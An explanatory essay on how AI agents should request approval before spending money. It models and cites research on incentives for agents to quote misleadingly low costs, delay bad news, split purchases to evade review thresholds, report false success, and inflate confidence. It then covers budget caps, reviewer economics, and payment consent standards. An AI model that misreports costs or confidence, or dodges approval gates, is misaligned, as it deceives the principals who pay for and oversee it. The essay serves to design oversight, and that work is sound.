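Suppose an agent earns a reward only when it finishes a job. An honest $15 quote gets approved 50% of the time, a misleading $9 quote gets approved 90% of the time, and the agent finishes 80% of approved jobs. The agent then earns a reward 40% of the time with the honest quote and 72% of the time with the misleading one.

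The same reward gives the agent a reason to delay bad news. If it reports at 3 a.m. that the repair will probably fail, the developer stops it and it earns nothing. If it carries on silently, it may have a 10% chance of finishing and earning the full reward. If a justified early stop earned a fifth of the full reward, the agent would do better by stopping whenever its chance of success was below 20%. But someone would have to check that the stop was justified, or an agent could collect the smaller reward by giving up on difficult jobs.

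A price threshold creates a reason to split purchases. If any step over $2 needs approval, an agent could replace a $6 query with four at $1.50 each. Splitting a query can also be good engineering, so the split alone doesn't show that the agent was trying to avoid review. A running total would include the full $6 whatever the reason for the split.

Drexler anticipated the problem with quotes, arguing that an adviser optimised to produce results will distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks to get its advice accepted. His remedy is to judge the advice only by what happens if the client accepts it. In the example above, the agent finishes 80% of approved jobs whichever quote it gives, so the misleading quote no longer earns a higher reward. This removes the reason to mislead but doesn't reward accuracy, so the agent could still quote badly by mistake. Drexler also warns that competition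 may favour AI systems whose advice is appealing over those whose advice is good.

Paying a fixed price prevents overruns, but it may lower the quality of the work. An agent service that keeps whatever it doesn't spend from a $9 fee has a reason to use a cheaper model and cut its reasoning short. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats an agent's hidden choice of language model and token budget as a case of moral hazard, the problem of paying for effort that the payer can't see. The paper's main model assumes that checking the result costs nothing, which is rarely true of a large code change.

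If nobody checks the result, the agent has a reason to report success even when it has failed. In the model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), any bonus for reporting success, however small, makes always reporting success the agent's best choice.

These arguments show that an agent could gain by misleading its principal, but they don't show that agents actually do so. An agent might quote $9 for a $15 job because it is optimistic or because it is deliberately quoting low. To tell which, a researcher has to keep the agent's information the same and change only what it gains from the quote.

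*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar experiment, but with confidence instead of cost. The researchers fixed each agent's proposed answer, supporting evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, reported confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than in a neutral repeat of the question. Of the agents that could pass the selection cutoff by reporting higher confidence, 95.8% did so. Optimism can't explain the increase, because it would have affected the neutral reports too.

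Penalising inaccurate confidence helped only partly. The researchers added a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still moved past the cutoff. A penalty may not be enough because an agent can still gain by exaggerating. If its true chance of success is 60%, claiming 80% raises its average penalty from 0.24 to 0.28, so it benefits from exaggerating whenever being selected is worth more than 0.04 to it.

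*The Confidence Game* (2026) describes a similar result for delegation, in a setting where the agent benefits when a user hands it a task, as a coding assistant's maker might. The language model in the experiments greatly inflated its confidence in nearly every situation.

So language models can distort their reports when a payoff encourages it, but this doesn't show that their low cost estimates are strategic. The agents whose token forecasts were too low were answering a researcher's question, and no approval depended on the number, so optimism or ignorance is the more likely explanation. Still, training could have made low estimates a habit that persists when nothing is at stake, and we can't rule that out from the forecasts alone.

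## When should an agent ask before it spends, and for how much?

For most routine jobs, an agent should start without asking and first request approval when its spending reaches a limit that about nine in ten similar jobs stay under. It should ask before any single step that could do damage worth far more than the reviewer's time. Both rules come from comparing the cost of a request with the losses it prevents.

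### Four policies for the same jobs

Every figure in this model is invented. A developer runs many repairs whose costs follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. The median job costs $4 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, so about two-thirds of jobs cost between $1.47 and $10.87. A few cost much more:

```
mean            = 4 × e^0.5     = $6.59
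90th percentile = 4 × e^1.2816  = $14.41
99th percentile = 4 × e^2.3263  = about $41
```

Each request takes two minutes of the developer's time, worth $2. When a job runs out of money, the developer approves whatever it needs to finish.

| Policy | Requests per job | Attention per job | Expected runaway loss per job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve $4 before the start | 1.5 | $3.00 | Depends on the reviewer |
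| Approve $14.41 before the start | 1.1 | $2.20 | Depends on the reviewer |
| Start at once, ask only at $14.41 | 0.1 | $0.20 | Depends on the reviewer |
| No limit | 0 | $0 | $25 |

If the developer approves only the median cost, the agent has to ask for more money on half the jobs, and the developer's attention adds $3 to work that costs $6.59. Approving the 90th-percentile cost reduces these further requests to a tenth of jobs and the cost of attention to $2.20. The request at the start accounts for $2 of that, so letting the agent start without asking, under the same limit, cuts the cost of attention to 20 cents.

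Removing the limit saves those 20 cents as well, but then nothing stops a runaway job. Suppose one job in 1,000 gets stuck in a loop and loses $25,000, about what the accounting agent spent in half an hour. That adds $25 to the average cost of a job, nearly four times the cost of the work. The one in 1,000 is a guess, but a limit that stops every such loop and costs 20 cents a job is worth having if more than one job in 125,000 runs away.

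Real costs can vary much more than this. The median and 99th percentile of the coding sessions in *TraceLab* imply a log standard deviation of about 2.4. With that spread and a $4 median, the 90th percentile would be nearly $90. A developer who set the limit at $14.41 would then get requests from 30% of jobs instead of 10%. This is another reason to base the limit on a record of similar jobs.

### Ending the job or asking for more

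A hard cap of $14.41, without letting the agent request more, cuts average spending per job from $6.59 to about $5.47. Jobs that finish under the cap contribute $4.03 to that average, and the 10% of jobs that reach it contribute $1.44.

Those jobs end unfinished. If a half-done repair is worthless, each finished repair costs $5.47 / 0.9, or about $6.08. An average job at this point still needs about $11, so the cap saves that much for every job it ends. A request adds $2, so the developer should prefer a request to an automatic end if a finished repair is worth more than about $13.

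The top-up needs a limit too. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a developer has the same chance of recognising a runaway agent each time it asks for money, a single open-ended approval leaves $21.60 of the $25 expected loss. If each approval instead grants another $14.41, the runaway agent has to keep asking. The developer refuses after about seven requests on average, and the loss is about $106 instead of $25,000. This assumes the developer judges every request afresh, which is optimistic after six approvals.

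With equal top-ups, the cost of a limit K is roughly:

```
cost per job = $2 × requests per job
             + runaways per job × K / chance of catching one at each request
```

A higher limit means fewer requests for approval but more money lost before each one. The limit with the lowest cost per job is about $47 for a developer who always recognises a runaway job and about $26 for one who recognises 13.6% of them. The exact amount matters little, because even a $14.41 limit costs 30 to 40 cents a job with either developer, compared with $25 with no limit.

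### When a request pays for itself

Suppose a share b of jobs are bad and each bad one causes a loss L. If a reviewer catches a share c of the bad jobs, an approval gate prevents an average loss of b × c × L on each job, and the principal pays for a request every time. So the gate pays when:

```
share of bad jobs × chance of catching one × loss avoided > cost of asking
```

Suppose each approval request costs $2, and one job in ten rests on a misunderstanding that would cost $100 to undo. A reviewer who catches 60% of these misunderstandings, the share of unrequested actions that people caught in Yan's study, prevents $6 of loss per request on average. A reviewer who catches 13.6% prevents only $1.36, less than the request costs, so the principal would do better not to require approval.

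The table shows how common bad jobs must be before a $2 request is worthwhile.

| Loss avoided | Reviewer catches all | Catches 60% | Catches 13.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 20% of jobs | 33% | Never worthwhile |
| $100 | 2% | 3.3% | 15% |
| $10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 680 |

Ordinary overspending on a $4 repair belongs in the top row, where asking is rarely worth it. Deleting a production database belongs in the bottom row or below it, where even a weak reviewer is worth paying for. But a weak reviewer would approve most deletions, so the principal also needs backups and restricted access.

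The rule leaves out the cost of refusing good work. If the reviewer in the $100 example also refuses 5% of good jobs, each worth $20 more than it costs, the refusals add an average of 90 cents to the cost of each request, and any delay adds more.

The timing of the request also matters. At the start, one job in 1,000 will become a runaway, and it looks like all the others. By $14.41, nine-tenths of the ordinary jobs have finished, so about one in 100 of those still running is a runaway. A request at that point prevents an average loss of about $34 compared with letting the job run without limit, even with the weak reviewer. The reviewer can also see what the agent has done so far. An irreversible first step needs separate approval beforehand, because a request at $14.41 would come too late.

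### How companies give managers money

Economists have studied a similar problem inside companies. *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) describes a division manager who knows more than headquarters about how productive an investment would be, and who wants more capital than headquarters would choose to give. Headquarters sets a limit, and the manager can spend freely up to it. The manager may ask for more, and headquarters sometimes pays for an audit before deciding.

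A much simplified version, again with invented figures, shows what the audits do. A job needs either $4 or $14. Only the agent knows which, and it always wants more money. If headquarters gave $14 to every agent that asked, they would all ask. So headquarters audits a share p of requests, and an agent it catches exaggerating gets only $4. An agent with a $4 job then has nothing to gain by exaggerating if:

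```
free limit ≥ (1 − p) × amount granted without an audit + p × $4
```

| Free limit | Granted without an audit | Requests headquarters must audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | $14 | 100% |
| $6 | $14 | 80% |
| $6 | $10 | 67% |

Raising the free limit to $6 reduces the temptation to exaggerate, but gives every cheap job $2 more than it needs. Granting only $10 without an audit reduces the temptation further, but leaves some expensive jobs underfunded. Harris and Raviv find the same distortions in their full model, with too much investment when capital is unproductive and too little when it is productive.

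*Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) examines when a higher level of management should let the level below it divide up the money. Delegation saves the cost of investigating proposals, so the higher level should delegate more when investigations are expensive. Delegation works in the model because the lower-level manager's preferences are similar, though not identical, to those of the level above.

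In *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets*, Malenko (2011) considers projects that arrive over time. Under certain conditions, the best system gives the manager a growing spending account and a size threshold for each project. The manager decides alone on projects below the threshold and pays for them from the account. The account keeps a running total of spending, which a price threshold alone does not do.

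The assumption that reviews are expensive carries over best to AI agents. The assumption about private information carries over only partly. Harris and Raviv's manager knows how productive the capital would be. An agent knows which files it has read and what it has tried, but it forecasts its own costs badly. An audit of its request therefore has to catch honest mistakes as well as exaggeration.

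Training that rewards finished jobs could give an agent a reason to want a bigger budget, even though it doesn't enjoy running a large division as a manager might. It is less clear whether audits would deter it from exaggerating. An earlier draft of *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* describes how headquarters can punish high spending today by being tougher in future. That works on a manager who will be there next year, but an agent that handles one job and then ends loses nothing if the next agent gets less, unless training connects the two. Even if random audits deter nothing, they would still show the principal how often the agent's requests are wrong.

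### Spending limits on coding agents

Some companies now manage their staff's use of AI much as Harris and Raviv describe. According to Particle News' *OpenAI adds detailed usage analytics and spend controls to ChatGPT Enterprise*, a company can set a default credit limit for its employees, who can request more through the platform. Managers see each employee's usage when they decide on these requests. Companies have long treated human buyers similarly. Amazon Business' *Buying Policies and Approvals* (2025) explains how to require approval for orders above a set amount, or for every order.

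Approving an employee's request for a higher limit may not be enough to let work continue. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explains that individual and workspace limits apply independently, so raising one employee's limit doesn't raise the workspace's.

A monthly limit is also a loose control on any single job. *The budget gate is the seatbelt*, a practitioner's blog post by The Production Agent, reports that Uber limited its staff to $1,500 a month for AI coding after using up its 2026 budget by April. That amount would pay for about 230 of the repairs in the model, or for a single repair that had gone badly wrong. The same post describes an agent that reached its own cap after 40 minutes in a loop at 2 a.m. A monthly allowance might not have stopped it until much later.

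On personal ChatGPT plans, OpenAI's Codex and its general work agent can spend purchased credits automatically once a user's included allowance runs out. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* warns that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" doesn't add an approval step. The model reads the instruction, but a separate billing system takes the credits, so the approval step has to be in the program that spends the money.

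OpenAI's automatic refills carry the same risk as the refill on Jenkins's wallet. If a customer with 40 credits left turns on refills with a minimum balance of 100 and a target of 500, the system may buy 460 credits at once. Personal users can set a monthly maximum. On business workspaces, OpenAI allows unlimited automatic purchases if the customer leaves the maximum blank.

The price of a token also depends on the model. A million tokens of new input cost 5 credits with GPT-5.6 Luna and 250 with GPT-6 Astra. A principal who approves a number of tokens could pay 50 times as much if the model changes, so a limit should be an amount of money.

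### Buying things for people

Personal agents that shop for their users mostly ask before every purchase. Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can pay through ChatGPT Wallet. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) says each payment requires a security check. According to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The payment network then issues a substitute card number, so the agent never sees the real one.

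An agent can do a lot before it needs the user's approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy without being told to, but starts the refund request only after the user approves.

A separate program called Sentinel controls everything that Muse, Meta's personal agent, sends to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse suggests an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Muse browses freely and stops only before actions that are hard to undo, because Meta's designers wanted to avoid approval fatigue. Stripe, which handles some of the payments, explains that the user approves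 the total for a purchase in the chat. At shops that don't accept Stripe's wallet, Muse gets a single-use card that works only for the approved purchase.

Estimate-then-approve works better for purchases than for computation because the developer approves the shop's exact price instead of a forecast. People took 8 seconds to answer a request in Yan's study, which costs 13 cents if the developer's time is valued at $60 an hour. If the developer refuses two-thirds of unwanted purchases, asking about a $40 item saves more than it costs when more than about one purchase in 200 is unwanted.

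For an agent that buys data for a cent at a time, asking for approval would cost 13 times as much as the purchase. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance by spending limit, category or period, according to a company statement quoted in Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). OpenAI and Visa are working on such controls, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that the controls could later cover coding agents that buy computing power. Few customers seem ready for this, as Mastercard says only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously.

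### Consent to a purchase or to a limit

The payment industry is writing standards for both kinds of consent. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft standard, gives each agent a digitally signed record of what its user agreed to.

| | Exact purchase | Standing limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mastercard's example | Three tennis balls for $5.99 | A racket and some balls for under $300 from one shop |
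| Who makes the final choice | The user | The agent |
| How long the consent lasts | About 15 minutes | 24 hours to 30 days |

Software can enforce the $300 limit and the choice of shop. But the draft treats details such as brand, colour and size as background information, so an agent could buy a $290 racket in the wrong size and stay within its permission.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also distinguishes between purchases made with the user present and those made without. A user who is present signs the final basket. Otherwise, the user signs a set of limits beforehand, and the agent signs the purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment companies use ordinary code to check the purchase against those limits. The consent screen must also run on ordinary code, because a language model could misrepresent what the user is signing. AP2 recommends that a standing permission expire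 as soon as the task allows. An agent may not use it for a second purchase unless the first was rejected, because a user who agreed to spend up to $300 once might otherwise pay several times.

Raising a standing limit can accidentally erase the record of past spending. To raise a limit, customers of Dakota, which sells payment software, used to have to cancel the agent's permission and create a new one, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now lets them amend the existing permission. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left instead of $20,000.

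Services that let agents pay in digital currency rely more on standing limits. Circle's *Custom policies* sets a default limit of 100 USDC a month, roughly $100, for an agent's wallet unless the customer chooses another limit. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* warns that checking whether a wallet holds enough money does not limit what the agent may spend. Without a separate rule, an agent with a funded wallet pays whatever the seller asks.

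### When nobody answers

An agent that gets no answer can wait, do work that needs no new approval, or go ahead. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on controlling agents, rules out going ahead because an absent operator has not given permission. The agent should stop the action and leave a short report with the reason, the current state and a proposed next step.

Waiting for approval can cost more than the extra spending. In the overnight repair, the agent needs another $2 at 2 a.m., enough for about 40 minutes of work at $3 an hour. If the developer needs the tests at seven and has nothing else to do, waiting 40 minutes for that work to finish would cost $40 of their time. Even if the extra work has only a 40% chance of success, going ahead overnight would save $16 of the developer's time on average for $2.

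But the agent shouldn't make that calculation itself, because it tends to underestimate the cost and overestimate its chances. The developer can make it before going to bed and leave an instruction such as "if I don't answer within half an hour, spend up to $4 more on model calls". The agent then has explicit permission to continue. The instruction shouldn't cover anything irreversible, no matter how long the developer takes to answer.

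What an agent can usefully do while it waits for approval depends on what it has run out of. If it needs permission to rent a server, it can keep repairing tests that don't require one. Similarly, Muse continues with its plan after the user closes the app and comes back when it needs approval, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout*. If the agent has used up its token budget, every further model call costs money that nobody has approved. It therefore has to write its summary before it reaches the limit, though an ordinary program can still run the tests and save the files afterward. In either case, the agent should avoid work that will be useless if the request is denied.

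A late answer may approve something that has changed. In the UT Austin lecture, an approval covers one exact action and expires after 15 minutes, and just before acting, the program checks again that nothing relevant has changed. The 15 minutes start when the person approves, so the request can wait all night. Mastercard's draft can limit how much an agent pays and to whom, but according to a proposal posted with the IETF, the main internet standards body, it doesn't tie the payment to conditions when it is made. If a colleague changes the code at 6 a.m., the agent should withdraw its 2 a.m. request and send a new one with a new price.
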